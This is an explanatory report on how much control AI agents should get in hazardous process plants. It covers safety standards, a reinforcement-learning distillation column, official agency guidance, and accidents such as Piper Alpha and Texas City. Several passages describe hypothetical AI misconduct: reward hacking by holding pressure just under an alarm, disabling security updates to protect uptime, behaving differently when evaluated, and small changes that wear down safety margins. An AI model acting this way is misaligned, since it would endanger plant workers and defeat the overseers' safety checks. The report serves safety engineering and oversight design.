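TR 5469 sets no requirements, but its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will. The new specification has three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples, and ISO/IEC registered the first as a project in May 2024. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project listing from the German standards body, gives a scope that includes the same three uses of AI as TR 5469. The comment period on a draft of the examples closed in April 2026, and none of the parts had been published in final form by May.

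IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard that the process industry's own standard builds on, is also under revision. According to IEC (2026), voting on part 1 of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and the new text clarifies how the standard applies to AI. A draft summarised in *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, from the British standards body BSI, uses the classes from TR 5469. It covers Class I software, and covers Class II software only together with the additional requirements of TS 22440. It doesn't cover Class III software, although engineers may still assign a safety integrity level (SIL) to the hardware that runs it. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

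### A distillation column run by reinforcement learning

The best evidence that AI can run a hazardous process comes from a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, which JSR owned until April 2022 and ENEOS Materials owns now. The plant makes butadiene, a flammable raw material for synthetic rubber, and uses a distillation column to separate it from substances with similar boiling points. The liquid in the column has to stay near a set level to protect product quality, while the plant recovers as much waste heat as possible to save steam. Rain or a sudden temperature change upsets this balance.

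Conventional automatic control could not manage both aims, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026). Yokogawa, an automation company that supported the article's production, had worked with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology to develop FKDPP, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that could set the valves directly.

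The algorithm did its trial and error on a simulator, which addressed the problem ISO/IEC call safe exploration. A learning system that tries random actions on a real process can cause an accident. Engineers then checked the model's choices against past operating data, including periods when problems occurred, and against live data from the plant. For six months, operators reviewed the model's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the control system.

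Direct control began on 17 January 2022 and ran for 35 days. Yokogawa (2022) reported that the products met their specifications, and Control Global adds that nobody had to take over manually. The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown and continued for almost a year, during which the outside temperature varied by about 40°C. Yokogawa (2023) reported that steam use and the related carbon dioxide emissions were 40% lower than under manual control. That figure covers only the steam used to maintain the liquid level, not the energy use of the whole plant. ENEOS Materials then adopted the system permanently. A manager at the company told a Yokogawa conference that by 2026 the system had run for more than four years without problems related to the model.

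The safeguards follow the division of labour proposed for the vessel. Fixed rules limit what the AI can do. The plant's alarms, safety instrumentation and interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold, stayed in service. Operators can switch the AI off and go back to ordinary control, and the companies planned in advance how to respond if it malfunctioned. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall that nervous operators called several times during the first 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

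All these accounts come from the supplier and its customer. They describe one column and two valves, and they omit the number of alarms and trips before and after the change. Four years is also a short time in safety engineering. Even if the AI caused no dangerous failures in that time, the true rate could be as high as 0.75 a year (3 divided by four years) at 95% confidence. IEC assumes that an ordinary control system has one dangerous failure in about eleven years, or about 0.09 a year. Showing that the AI does as well would take about 34 years without a dangerous failure, or one such year on each of 34 similar columns.

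The evidence on drift is mixed too. Yokogawa reported in 2023 that the same model remained usable after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. In a later account, it mentioned a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after the shutdown that followed the first trial. The column may show that a model can last for years with expert attention, but it is weaker evidence that a model can be left alone.

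### How an AI controller can wear down the protection around it

Keeping AI out of the SIS doesn't stop it from affecting safety. ISO/IEC's example of a Level C use is an AI that raises or lowers the demand rate, which is how often the safety function has to act. An AI controller can raise that rate without making an obvious mistake. Suppose the agent learns that running the vessel at 44 bar saves energy. Once a year, a disturbance adds 6 bar before the control valve can correct it. The pressure used to peak at 46 bar, but now it reaches 50 bar and the SIS has to act. Demands become about ten times as frequent, and so do overpressures that the SIS fails to stop.

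Yearly testing no longer gives much protection if demands become more frequent still. With yearly tests, a PFD of 0.009 corresponds to a hidden dangerous fault about once in 55 years. If a demand comes once in ten years, technicians will usually find that fault before the function is needed. But at ten demands a year, a demand will usually come before the next test, so almost every hidden fault leads to an overpressure. At that rate, the function is no longer in the low-demand mode for which its designers calculated the PFD.

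An AI controller might also create situations the fixed trips weren't designed for. Suppose the shutdown valve takes five seconds to close, and the designers set the trip at 50 bar, assuming the pressure never rises faster than 0.2 bar a second. The pressure would then peak at about 51 bar. If the agent opened the inlet while closing an outlet, the pressure might rise by 2 bar a second and reach 60 bar, even though the SIS worked perfectly. The Yokkaichi staff say that a person can't operate the column's two valves at the same time but the AI can. This helps it save steam, but it also means a hazard analysis based on human habits may no longer hold.

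The agent's goals can also cause trouble. A model can achieve a high score in a way its designers did not intend, which ISO/IEC call reward hacking. An agent that earned points for high pressure and lost them for every alarm could hold the vessel at 44.9 bar for weeks, just below the alarm at 45 bar.

### Limits on the controller and a count of demands

Defenders of AI control reply that conventional limits can prevent most of this. The simplest are caps on the pressure target, how far the valve may open and how quickly it may move. Capping the target at 41 bar would rule out the energy-saving strategy at 44 bar. But ISO/IEC warn that very tight limits leave the AI imitating the limiter, which removes the reason for using the AI.

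Limits on the valve alone are also too crude, because the pressure keeps rising for a while after the valve moves. Engineers can instead calculate in advance which combinations of pressure and rate of change leave a conventional controller enough time to recover. For example, 46 bar might be acceptable if the pressure is falling, while 43 bar might be unacceptable if it is rising fast. When the vessel approaches the edge of the acceptable region, the conventional controller takes over. ISO/IEC call this technique a control barrier function. Its reliability depends on how well the engineers understand the vessel's behavior.

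The company can also count demands and withdraw the agent if they become too frequent. At the old rate of one in ten years, the chance of two or more demands in the same year is only about 0.5%, so a second demand within a year would be a strong warning. But if the agent had raised the rate to one a year, the chance of two or more in the first year would still be only 26%. The company would learn much sooner by counting milder events, such as alarms at 45 bar and times when the limiter overrules the agent. While the company gathers this evidence, the SIS should still handle more than 99% of real demands.

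The demand rate may even fall. The Yokkaichi operators had been adjusting their valves about 35,000 times a year, and they could make a mistake each time. An AI that holds the process steadier than people can would need the safety function less often, and counting the demands would also show this.

Limits and counts are less useful against dangers nobody has anticipated, because both depend on someone choosing the right quantities to watch. So before giving the agent the control valve, the company would have to repeat the vessel's hazard analysis for a controller that can move several valves at once. If the pressure could now rise faster than the original designers assumed, the company would also have to lower the 50-bar trip point.

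## The case for a human decision on both

A third position gives the AI agent neither permission. On the vessel, the agent could warn the control room at 43 bar that a rupture was likely, or suggest a new setting for the inlet valve, and an operator would decide what to do. The safety instrumented system (SIS) would still close the inlet at 50 bar by itself. Supporters accept automatic shutdown when it follows a fixed, tested rule, but they want a person to decide whether to act on a learned model's output.

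### Official guidance on AI in industrial plants

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* is the main text for this view. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it on 3 December 2025 with eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain.

The agencies' firmest advice is that large language models, which can invent plausible but false information, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial environments. They say only that AI in general may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and they list, without objection, plant controllers that use small predictive models to detect anomalies or keep equipment in a known safe state. The case against an agent built on a language model is therefore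 stronger than the case against a narrow model trained on the vessel's readings.

For normal operations, the agencies advise companies to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them and AI may respond too slowly for some equipment. Where an AI does change control logic, they recommend using safety thresholds or a second sensor to bring a person in. On the vessel, a reading above 42 bar on a separate gauge could return control of the inlet valve to the operator.

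CISA and its partners also want operators to know how many false alarms an AI raises for each real danger it detects. When real dangers are rare, even an accurate agent can produce mostly false alarms. These can cause needless downtime, and they distract operators, who may then make mistakes.

The agencies write, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." They treat an AI as another tool that people make and answer for.

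The guidance is voluntary and has no separate advice for an agent that can only stop a process. Its warning about safety decisions would cover a trip, since closing the shutdown valve is a safety decision, but the agencies do not discuss whether a mistaken stop is less serious than a mistaken start. In its summary, the NSA (2025), the US signals intelligence agency that co-wrote the guidance, recommends a human in the loop for "critical decisions".

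### Whether the advice changed in 2026

Much stronger AI models appeared in 2026, but the agencies did not relax their advice. In May, six of them issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), which recommends agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and requires human approval before any high-impact action. People must also decide in advance which actions need approval, because an agent that decided this could exempt its own actions.

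This later guidance covers office and business computing and refers readers to the December text for industrial plants. Beyond reliability, it warns that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated, which would make a good test result weaker evidence than it seems. The agencies also warn of what ISO/IEC call reward hacking, giving the example of an agent that must maximise a system's uptime and so disables security updates to avoid restarts. An agent rewarded for uninterrupted production might have a similar reason not to recommend a trip.

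In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice on human approval and suggested starting with lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy. In August, it responded to an incident with an AI agent by issuing a notice that again called for a person to review and approve agents' actions. But the May guidance explicitly ties its caution to the current state of security practices, evaluation methods and standards, so better ones could justify wider permissions.

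### What an operator knows and can check

Suppose the vessel is at 43 bar and the agent reports that it will probably rupture within the hour. The operator may know that a technician replaced the temperature sensor that morning and has not yet calibrated it. The operator can call the technician, compare the reading with a local gauge and ask someone nearby whether the vessel sounds normal. CISA recommends this kind of check, and its list of alternative sensors includes vibration readings, voltages and the human senses. If the vessel is in danger, the operator can choose a gentler response than a trip, such as reducing the feed.

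The other reason to require a person's approval is that it at least identifies who made the decision and can be held responsible. An operator can explain the decision to an inquiry and may lose a job or a licence over it. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that when several AI agents contribute to an action, investigators may struggle to establish which one caused the error.

Requiring human approval does not ensure that the person has real control over the outcome. An operator who can't tell why the agent expects a rupture may approve every shutdown to be safe, or reject every one after a run of false warnings. CISA and its partners recommend AI that explains its outputs, but consider it an open question whether current explanation techniques are adequate for industrial use. They also warn that people who rely on AI may miss dangers the AI misses, and may lose the skills to run the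 plant without it. A company would have to keep its operators in practice to prevent their approval from gradually becoming a formality.

For normal operations, the main drawback of human approval is that it takes up the operators' time. If the operators of the Yokkaichi column had kept approving every setting after the six-month trial, the AI would have saved them little work, but the column would have been just as safe because they could always have kept running it as before. A protective shutdown is different because the harm may occur before an operator approves the shutdown.

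### Process safety time

Process safety time is the interval between the failure that starts an upset and the harm that follows if no protection acts. An operator has only part of that time, because the upset must first set off an alarm and the plant takes time to respond after the operator acts.

Suppose the vessel could rupture at 60 bar, and ignore the relief valve. An operator needs one minute to notice an alarm, four to work out the cause and three to cut the feed, or eight minutes in all. Two blockages, one partial and one complete, raise the pressure from 40 bar at different speeds:

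| Time from the start of the upset | Slow rise (0.5 bar a minute) | Fast rise (0.2 bar a second) |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent's warning at 43 bar | 6 minutes | 15 seconds |
| Alarm at 45 bar | 10 minutes | 25 seconds |
| SIS trip at 50 bar | 20 minutes | 50 seconds |
| Possible rupture at 60 bar | 40 minutes | 100 seconds |

In the slow case, the operator cuts the feed at 49 bar, 18 minutes after the upset begins, and avoids a trip. Even if the SIS were broken, the operator would have half an hour between the alarm and a possible rupture. That is enough time to send a colleague to close a valve by hand, and the agent's warning adds four minutes.

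In the fast case, the vessel could rupture 75 seconds after the alarm, while the operator is still working out the cause. The agent's warning adds only ten seconds. Only automation can act in time, and the SIS does, stopping the pressure rise at about 51 bar.

Requiring human approval therefore does no harm in either case as long as the SIS works. It becomes dangerous when an upset is too fast for a person and the fixed trip doesn't detect it. Suppose corrosion has weakened the vessel so that it could rupture at 47 bar, below the trip point. In the fast case, the pressure goes from 43 to 47 bar in 20 seconds. An agent with permission to trip could close the inlet at about 44 bar, but an operator would be too late. Defenders of human decisions can reply that corrosion takes months or years. If the agent can infer from the maintenance log that the wall is thin, it can tell an engineer long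 before the upset, and the engineer can lower the trip point.

### How much an operator's response is worth

HSE puts the failure rate for operators at usually one in ten and at best one in a hundred, which amounts to a tenfold or hundredfold reduction in risk. Engineers count this reduction only if the operator has enough time, a clear alarm and a known action to take. They also avoid counting the same person twice, so if the safety calculation already relies on an operator to respond to the 45-bar alarm, an AI warning to the same operator is not a second independent layer.

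The earlier reliability figures give a rough idea of what human approval costs. An agent that could trip the vessel by itself cut the probability of failure on demand (PFD) from 0.009 to 0.0068, by noticing half of the dangerous rises that a failed transmitter missed. If an operator has to approve each trip and does so nine times in ten, the agent's warnings prevent 45% of those failures instead of 50%, which leaves 55% of the transmitter's 0.0044:

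0.55 × 0.0044 + 0.0046 ≈ 0.0070

Requiring approval therefore removes only about a tenth of the agent's benefit if the operator has enough time to respond. If the operator acted on only half of the agent's warnings because they trusted it less, the total would be 0.0079, and half of the benefit would be lost. If the operator had too little time to respond, the total would return to 0.009.

People can also work around failed equipment, which this calculation omits. If the SIS logic fails, the agent's call for a shutdown has no effect, but an operator can press the manual shutdown button. If the shutdown valve fails, the agent's call is again useless, but the operator can have someone close a different valve.

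### The platforms that kept pumping to Piper Alpha

All of this assumes that an operator with enough time will be willing to stop production. On 6 July 1988, an explosion and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform run by Occidental, and killed 167 people. Two neighbouring platforms, Occidental's Claymore and Texaco's Tartan, shared an export pipeline with Piper Alpha and kept sending oil into it while Piper Alpha burned.

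According to Macleod and Richardson's *Piper Alpha*, the emergency valve between the burning platform and a pipeline carrying oil from neighbouring platforms apparently failed to close tightly. Oil flowed backwards through the valve and fed a fire beneath the high-pressure gas pipelines, which burst one after another.

SINTEF's *Rammebetingelser som bakenforliggende faktorer for ulykker*, a Norwegian study of the conditions behind major accidents, describes the events on Claymore. Its account follows the report of the public inquiry led by the judge Lord Cullen. The two main figures are Claymore's manager and his operations superintendent.

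| Time (approximate) | Piper Alpha | Claymore |
|---|---|---|
| 22:00 | First explosion | The manager learns of the mayday call but thinks Piper Alpha can control the fire |
| 22:15 | Fire and thick black smoke | The superintendent asks to shut the oil pipeline; the manager sees steady pipeline pressure and continues |
| 22:20 | Tartan's gas pipeline bursts | The telephone link fails; the superintendent raises a shutdown again |
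| 22:30 | Fire spreads and people are in the sea | The superintendent asks a third time; the manager expects Piper Alpha's fire pumps to cope |
| 22:50 | A second gas pipeline bursts | The manager reaches his superiors onshore by satellite, and one of them orders a shutdown |
| 23:00 | The fire continues | Claymore begins a gradual shutdown, which takes ten minutes |

The fire pumps the manager relied on delivered no water. The crew had set them to manual start to protect divers, and nobody could reach them through the smoke and flames. Claymore's staff could have stopped production at once with an emergency shutdown, but they chose a gradual one to avoid problems with the compressors. Tartan also began its shutdown late, at about 22:40 according to Macleod and Richardson, or after 22:55 according to SINTEF.

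Cullen concluded that the first gas pipeline would probably have lasted longer if the neighbours had stopped producing oil before 22:20. He was less sure about the effect of a later stop. Stopping the gas would probably not have saved the platform, because, as Macleod and Richardson explain, the neighbours could not have emptied the gas pipelines quickly enough.

### Authority that the manager did not use

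Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha* gives a common explanation, that the neighbouring crews did not feel empowered to stop production without instructions from shore. On Claymore, though, the manager had formal authority, because Occidental's emergency manual allowed him to shut down on his own initiative. Cullen found that the manager did not want to take responsibility for doing so, and that the shutdown resulted directly from the order from shore. The manager testified that he had made the decision himself.

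The same manual gave him a reason to wait, because under its procedure the platform in trouble was supposed to start the shutdown of the whole system by alerting the others. He testified that he would have stopped if Piper Alpha's crew had asked, but the first explosion had wrecked the platform's control room and cut its communications. During an emergency on Piper Alpha in 1984, nobody had asked Claymore to stop, and SINTEF lists that experience among the influences on his decision.

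The Claymore case is difficult for the view that AI should only advise, because the manager already had a competent adviser, the superintendent, who recommended a shutdown early and kept raising it. An advisory AI in the same role might have had no more success. Permission to trigger a shutdown might not have solved the problem either. Claymore itself was in no danger and its pipeline readings were steady, so an agent that watched only Claymore's instruments would have had no reason to act. It would have needed to understand the radio reports of a fire on another platform.

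Supporters of human decisions reply that training can overcome this hesitation. Cullen thought that regular exercises for a major fire on a connected platform would have prevented many of the misunderstandings and delays. He also recommended that regulators require every operator to have a procedure for stopping production when continuing could worsen an emergency on a connected installation. A manager with such a procedure knows beforehand when to stop and doesn't have to justify the decision alone. Today's offshore stop-work authority addresses the same reluctance by protecting workers from reprisals.

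This reply is convincing for emergencies that a company can foresee and rehearse. It is weaker for the agent's most valuable warnings, which would concern unfamiliar combinations of readings that no drill had covered. A company could instead give the operator a deadline. The agent would announce that it will trip the system in ten minutes, and the operator could cancel the trip after checking the vessel. If the operator hesitated, the result would be a shutdown instead of continued production. But this would go beyond what the agencies advise, because the agent could take a high-impact action without anyone's approval.

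## The case for judging each action by its consequences

Under trip-only permission, the agent may stop the vessel but not run it. A fourth position is that permission for each action should depend instead on how much harm it would do if the agent took it wrongly, how much harm would follow if nobody took it when it was needed, how easily somebody could undo it, and whether there is time for a person to decide. The agent might then be free to reduce the vessel's feed, which is an operating action, but not to open a vent, which is a protective one.

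### Stopping halfway

In *Physical AI Safety*, an article for the trade magazine Automation World, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) argues that physical actions are not "atomic". A bank transfer is atomic because the bank's software either completes it or leaves both accounts unchanged, but a robot arm that stops while lifting a drum leaves the drum in the air. Gill-Lakhowal therefore recommends that companies approve "exit states" in advance, which define what a robot should do if somebody withdraws its permission partway through a task. Gill-Lakhowal also recommends testing these by withdrawing permission at random moments and comparing the robot's behaviour with the plan.

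Some industrial standards define states between running and stopped. The OPC Foundation's *6.3.8 PackMLExecuteStateMachineType*, a reference page for a standard set of machine states, includes "Suspended", in which a machine makes no product while it waits for outside conditions to clear. The machine then usually resumes without an operator. A strict rule that let AI agents only trigger shutdowns would forbid them from resuming production in this way.

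In *ARC-2*, Eide and Holt (2026) consider a robot that loses its authorisation while moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair. They propose that it slow down, bring the patient to a supported position and ask a qualified person to take over. It would make a controlled stop only if nobody took over in time, though a collision could justify cutting the power immediately. They have no test data for this procedure, but it follows an established principle. The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes between cutting power at once, stopping under control before cutting power, and stopping with the power still on, and engineers choose among them by assessing the risks.

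Gill-Lakhowal also points out that a safe action can still be unauthorised. If the agent lowered the vessel's pressure target from 40 bar to 39, nothing would break, but a technician might be relying on a steady 40 bar to calibrate a transmitter. The consequence test is therefore a method for the engineers who write the permissions, and it does not allow the agent to do whatever it considers harmless.

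There is some evidence against relying on an agent's own judgement of harm. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports on RoboHarm, a benchmark in which three AI models controlled real robot arms and received instructions for five hazardous tasks. The models explicitly refused 22 times in 300 trials, 20 of them by one model on one task. The benchmark tested responses to dangerous orders, which is a different skill from predicting what a valve will do, but the results suggest that physical limits should not depend on a model's willingness to refuse.

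### Putting numbers on the test

Suppose the agent warns of a danger that the safety instrumented system (SIS) can't detect. Let p be the chance that the warning is right, W the cost of acting needlessly and M the harm if nobody acts. Let q be the chance that a person, if asked, fails to act in time. The agent should be able to act alone when

p × q × M > (1 − p) × W

The left side is the expected cost of waiting for a person, and the right side is the expected cost of a needless action. Reversibility affects W, because a mistake that someone can undo in minutes costs little. The time available affects q, which is 1 if a person can't respond in time. (The formula assumes that the action always works and that a person would reject every false warning.)

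The earlier invented figures put a needless closure of the inlet at $200,000 and a rupture at $100 million. Suppose also that a needless cut in the feed costs $20,000 and that one warning in 100 is right:

| Action and time available | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of needless action | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the inlet, enough time for an operator (q = 0.1) | $100,000 | $198,000 | Operator |
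| Close the inlet, too little time (q = 1) | $1,000,000 | $198,000 | Agent |
| Cut the feed, enough time for an operator (q = 0.1) | $100,000 | $19,800 | Agent |

Who should decide on an action can therefore depend on how fast the pressure is rising. A small change in p can also change the result. If two warnings in 100 were right, the two costs in the first row would be almost equal, and a company can't measure p that precisely for an event it rarely sees. The formula is more useful for comparing actions than for settling close cases.

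### Seven permissions on the vessel

| Action | If the agent is wrong | If nobody does it in time | Undoing it | Who should hold the permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the inlet | Lost production and a restart | Rupture, possibly within two minutes | A person resets the valve after checks | Agent; in a slow rise, the operator gets time to cancel |
| Cut the feed to a set minimum | Some lost production | The pressure keeps rising and may require a trip | The operator restores the feed in minutes | Agent |
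| Open a vent to the flare | Wasted gas, and danger if the flare is overloaded | Rupture, if the inlet valve and relief valve also fail | Nobody can recover the gas | Operator; the relief valve still opens by itself |
| Raise the pressure target | Less margin and more demands on the SIS | Slightly higher energy costs | Minutes, once somebody notices | Agent up to 41 bar, operator above that |
| Change the trip setting | Protection may act too late | Usually no harm for days or weeks | Quick, once somebody notices | Engineers, through formal change control |
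| Bypass the trip | No automatic trip in an emergency | A postponed test or repair | Quick, but easy to forget | Shift supervisor, for a limited time |
| Reset after a trip | Gas enters a damaged vessel | More lost production | Another trip, if the valve still works | Operator, once somebody has found the cause |

Closing the inlet and opening the vent both lower the pressure, but only the vent sends gas out of the vessel. Margetts (1987), in *Procedures for the Safety Assessment of Programmable Logic Controllers*, calls disposing of vented material a major problem with relief valves. An operator can check whether the flare has room for more gas and whether people are working near it.

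Changing the trip setting or bypassing the trip is dangerous because a mistake may have no visible effect until a test or an emergency. Neither is urgent, so waiting to ask a person does almost no harm, even when the change would make the protection more cautious.

The pressure target is the hardest of the seven to classify. Koelemij (2026), a consultant on industrial cyber risk, warns in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* that a faulty or hacked AI could make a series of small changes that each look plausible but together use up the plant's safety margin. Ten increases of 0.5 bar would take the vessel from 40 bar to its alarm at 45. The limit therefore has to apply to the target itself, as the 41-bar cap does, as well as to the size of each change. Koelemij accepts AI control within monitored limits that people can override, but would bar AI from changing trip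 settings, shutdown logic or bypasses.

Engineers can enforce such a list outside the model. IEC recommends equipment that lets the control system write only to specific variables in the SIS, with a check that the SIS has received the right selection. The agent could have access to nothing in the SIS except the variable that requests a trip. A separate limiter in the control system would keep the feed and the pressure target within their permitted ranges.

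### Actions between running and tripping

An agent that is only allowed to trip the plant can either close the inlet or only warn the operator. Cutting the feed is often better than either. In the discussion of process safety time, the complete blockage raised the pressure by 12 bar a minute because no gas left the vessel. The partial blockage raised it by only 0.5 bar a minute, so about 96% of the gas must still have been getting out. If the set minimum is 30% of the normal feed and the agent cuts the feed to that level during the partial blockage, more gas leaves than enters, so the pressure falls and the plant avoids a trip.

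With the complete blockage, the same cut only slows the pressure rise, from 12 bar a minute to 3.6. The vessel would then take nearly five minutes, instead of 85 seconds, to go from 43 bar to a possible rupture at 60. An operator needs eight minutes, so either the agent or the SIS still has to close the inlet. The cut also needs a working control valve, and a stuck one may have caused the problem. An intermediate action can therefore supplement the trip but not replace it.

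Process engineers already use such actions. In a podcast by the safety consultancy Kenexis, its president, Ed Marszal, describes a refinery reactor that burns hydrogen sulphide as a step in recovering sulphur. Some refineries add pure oxygen to the air to process more waste, but too much oxygen can set the catalyst on fire. A high-temperature trip protects against this by closing the reactor's inlets.

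If the temperature sensor for that trip fails, the refinery could close the inlets, but then it couldn't process its waste and might have to shut down entirely. Continuing to run without the sensor risks a fire that destroys the catalyst. Marszal's solution is to shut off only the pure oxygen and continue on air. The refinery processes a little less, and a fire becomes less likely while technicians replace the sensor.

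IEC's standard allows this kind of response to a fault in the protection system. The specified action can be to shut down only the part of the process that relies on the faulty equipment. Where a safety function has no backup, the plant can also keep running during the repair if other measures reduce the risk by at least as much as the working function did. The plant must go to a safe state if the repair takes longer than the safety calculation assumed. Marszal says the assumed time is almost always 72 hours.

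A defender of trip-only permission could reply that a trip can cover part of a plant, so the refinery's engineers could make closing the oxygen valve a separate trip and let the agent trigger it. Reducing the vessel's feed to 30% is harder to treat as a trip, because the vessel keeps running. An agent that could reduce the feed at any time, and raise it again afterwards, would control the production rate.

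The usual remedy is to let the agent reduce the feed but require an operator to restore it. Eide and Holt propose a similar asymmetry for robots, whose permissions would shrink automatically when their behaviour drifts but expand only after human review. They reason that people can undo a needless restriction but may not be able to undo the harm from too much freedom. The direction of an action therefore still matters under the consequence test, because it suggests which mistakes people can undo.

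### A batch reactor in mid-reaction

The gas vessel has an obvious safe state, but a chemical reactor may not. Suppose one chemical flows into a reactor over five hours and reacts with another already inside, giving off heat. Cooling water at 20°C and an agitator, which stirs the mixture, keep the batch at 80°C.

According to HSE's *Chemical reaction hazards and the risk of thermal runaway* (2014), the rate of a reaction roughly doubles with every 10°C rise. If the batch warmed to 110°C, it would produce about eight times as much heat. The cooling water would remove only one and a half times as much, because the temperature difference between the batch and the water would have grown from 60°C to 90°C. Unless the reaction ran out of material, the temperature would keep climbing in a thermal runaway.

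| Action | Effect in mid-reaction | Who should hold the permission |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the feed | Adds no more material, but what is already inside keeps reacting | Agent |
| Stop the cooling | Heat builds up | Nobody until the reaction is over |
| Stop the agitator | Unreacted chemicals accumulate and cooling becomes less effective | Operator, at steps where the procedure allows it |
| Increase the cooling | Removes heat, but overcooling lets unreacted chemicals accumulate | Agent, down to a fixed minimum temperature |
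| Restart the agitator or the feed | May make accumulated chemicals react all at once | Operator, after technical advice |
| Dump the batch into cold water | Stops the reaction but usually ruins the batch | SIS at a fixed limit; agent if an operator would be too slow |

The restart entry reflects a 1993 runaway reaction at a German plant. *What If Your Agitator Fails?* (2018), a bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), attributes it to workers adding a reactant with the agitator off and then starting the agitator. Stopping an agitator is sometimes routine, for instance to take a sample, and AIChE (2023) advises that procedures must explain when to stop and restart it.

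The permissions also have to change during the batch. Margetts notes that if something fails while workers are filling or emptying a reactor, the response should be to abandon the sequence and set the valves to their safe positions. An emergency during the reaction calls for stopping the reaction. In Margetts's example, the trip opens a valve that drops the batch into a tank of cold water, opens the cooling valves and the vent, and then closes the inlets.

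An action's effect also depends on the reactor's temperature. *Technical Process Safety Seminar*, training material from the Institution of Chemical Engineers, describes an unstable point above which a reaction produces heat faster than its cooling system removes it. Below that temperature, the agent can help by increasing the cooling, but above it the reactor may need a stronger measure, such as dumping the batch.

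### Where the two rules give different answers

A crude direction rule, which lets the agent stop anything but start nothing, would be dangerous in this reactor because the agent could stop the agitator and the cooling pump but could not open the cooling valve further. Trip-only permission is safer because the agent can only trigger a sequence that engineers have designed, including the valves it opens. Both trip-only permission and the consequence test would also leave people in control of the vessel's vent, trip setting, bypass and reset.

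The consequence test and trip-only permission differ mainly on mild actions. The consequence test lets the agent cut the vessel's feed, adjust its pressure target within 1 bar and increase the reactor's cooling, because mistakes there do little harm and somebody can correct them. But it is stricter about some trips. When an operator has time to check, the agent must give them a chance to cancel before it closes the inlet or dumps a batch.

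### The objection that the list is too long

Critics reply that each extra permission gives the agent another way to be wrong. In the earlier example, a corroded vessel could rupture at 47 bar. During a complete blockage, an agent that can only trigger shutdowns could close the inlet in time. An agent with more options might instead cut the feed to 30% at 43 bar, and the vessel could rupture 67 seconds later, before the SIS acted.

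Actions can also be dangerous in combination. If the agent cut the feed just as an operator opened the vent, the vessel could lose pressure so quickly that the expanding gas chilled the steel and made it brittle. Seven actions make 21 pairs, and more if their order matters. Marszal has seen only a handful of cases in which two safety functions together created a new hazard, but he notes that hazard analyses usually examine one deviation at a time, so a team may miss such cases unless a checklist includes them.

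Defenders of the consequence test answer that hazardous plants already do much of this analysis. IEC's standard requires them to define a safe state for every safety function, which Kenexis describes as harder than it sounds. They must also specify a response time for each function that falls within the process safety time, and identify dangerous combinations of its outputs. For batch reactors, HSE expects companies to consider failures of cooling and agitation and the time available to respond. Its 2014 leaflet says risk assessment is a legal duty but need not be slow or expensive, because the effort should match the complexity and the risk.

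Teams could use the same methods to review an agent's permissions. Margetts had three or four specialists go through a reactor's trip logic step by step, using prompts such as "no", "more", "early" and "late". When they applied the prompts to temperature, they found that the logic ignored how fast it was rising, which led to an additional alarm and trip. For the vessel, a team could ask what would happen if the agent cut the feed too early, too late, too far or not at all. Margetts concedes that the method takes more time and meetings, but expects it to make start-up faster and operation safer.

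This reply is convincing only for plants whose analyses are good. The European Commission's *MAHBulletin* (2016) reviewed 90 accidents involving runaway reactions and named the failure to do a proper hazard analysis as one of the main factors. In at least seven, the company had no procedure for assessing changes to the plant. A company that doesn't know its chemicals accumulate when mixing stops might let an agent stop the agitator. Trip-only permission also depends on hazard analysis, but mainly on the analysis of the trip itself, which engineers need whether or not the plant has an AI agent.

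## Whether an AI agent would catch dangers that existing protection misses

The vessel's safety instrumented system (SIS) handles more than 99% of demands, so an AI agent's permission to trip is useful only for the rest. Existing protection can miss a danger because nobody designed protection for it, because the protection is broken or bypassed, or because people override it. Investigators of three well-known accidents recorded enough detail to work out when someone reading the plant's data carefully could have recognised the danger, and whether a trip would then have helped.

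### Texas City: no trip for a high level

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a 170-foot distillation tower after a month of maintenance. For over three hours they pumped in flammable liquid without letting any out. The tower overflowed and a vapour cloud exploded at 13:20, killing 15 people. The readings below come from the *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) by the CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents.

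| Time | Level on the operator's screen | True level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 | 8 feet | 140 feet |
| 13:04 | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

The level transmitter measured only a five-foot span near the bottom of the tower and was miscalibrated. One high-level alarm had been on since 03:09, and a separate one never sounded. The tower had no automatic device to prevent overfilling.

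The flow readings contradicted the level reading. At 10:10 they showed 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving. (The outlet valve was shut, so the 4,100 was false.) The tower held about 22 barrels per foot of height, so by these readings the level should have been rising by about 30 feet an hour, but the screen showed it falling. The control system displayed the two flows on separate screens and did not compare them.

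An agent that compared them could have noticed the contradiction by about 10:20. A cautious agent might have assumed, as the operators did, that the liquid was filling nearby pipes and heat exchangers. But by 11:16, two hours before the explosion, that equipment would have had to hold more than 900 barrels.

An agent trained on past start-ups might have missed the danger. Only one of the last 19 start-ups had kept the tower's level within the transmitter's range and the pressure within its alarm limits, so the agent would have classified a tower filled above the transmitter's range as normal.

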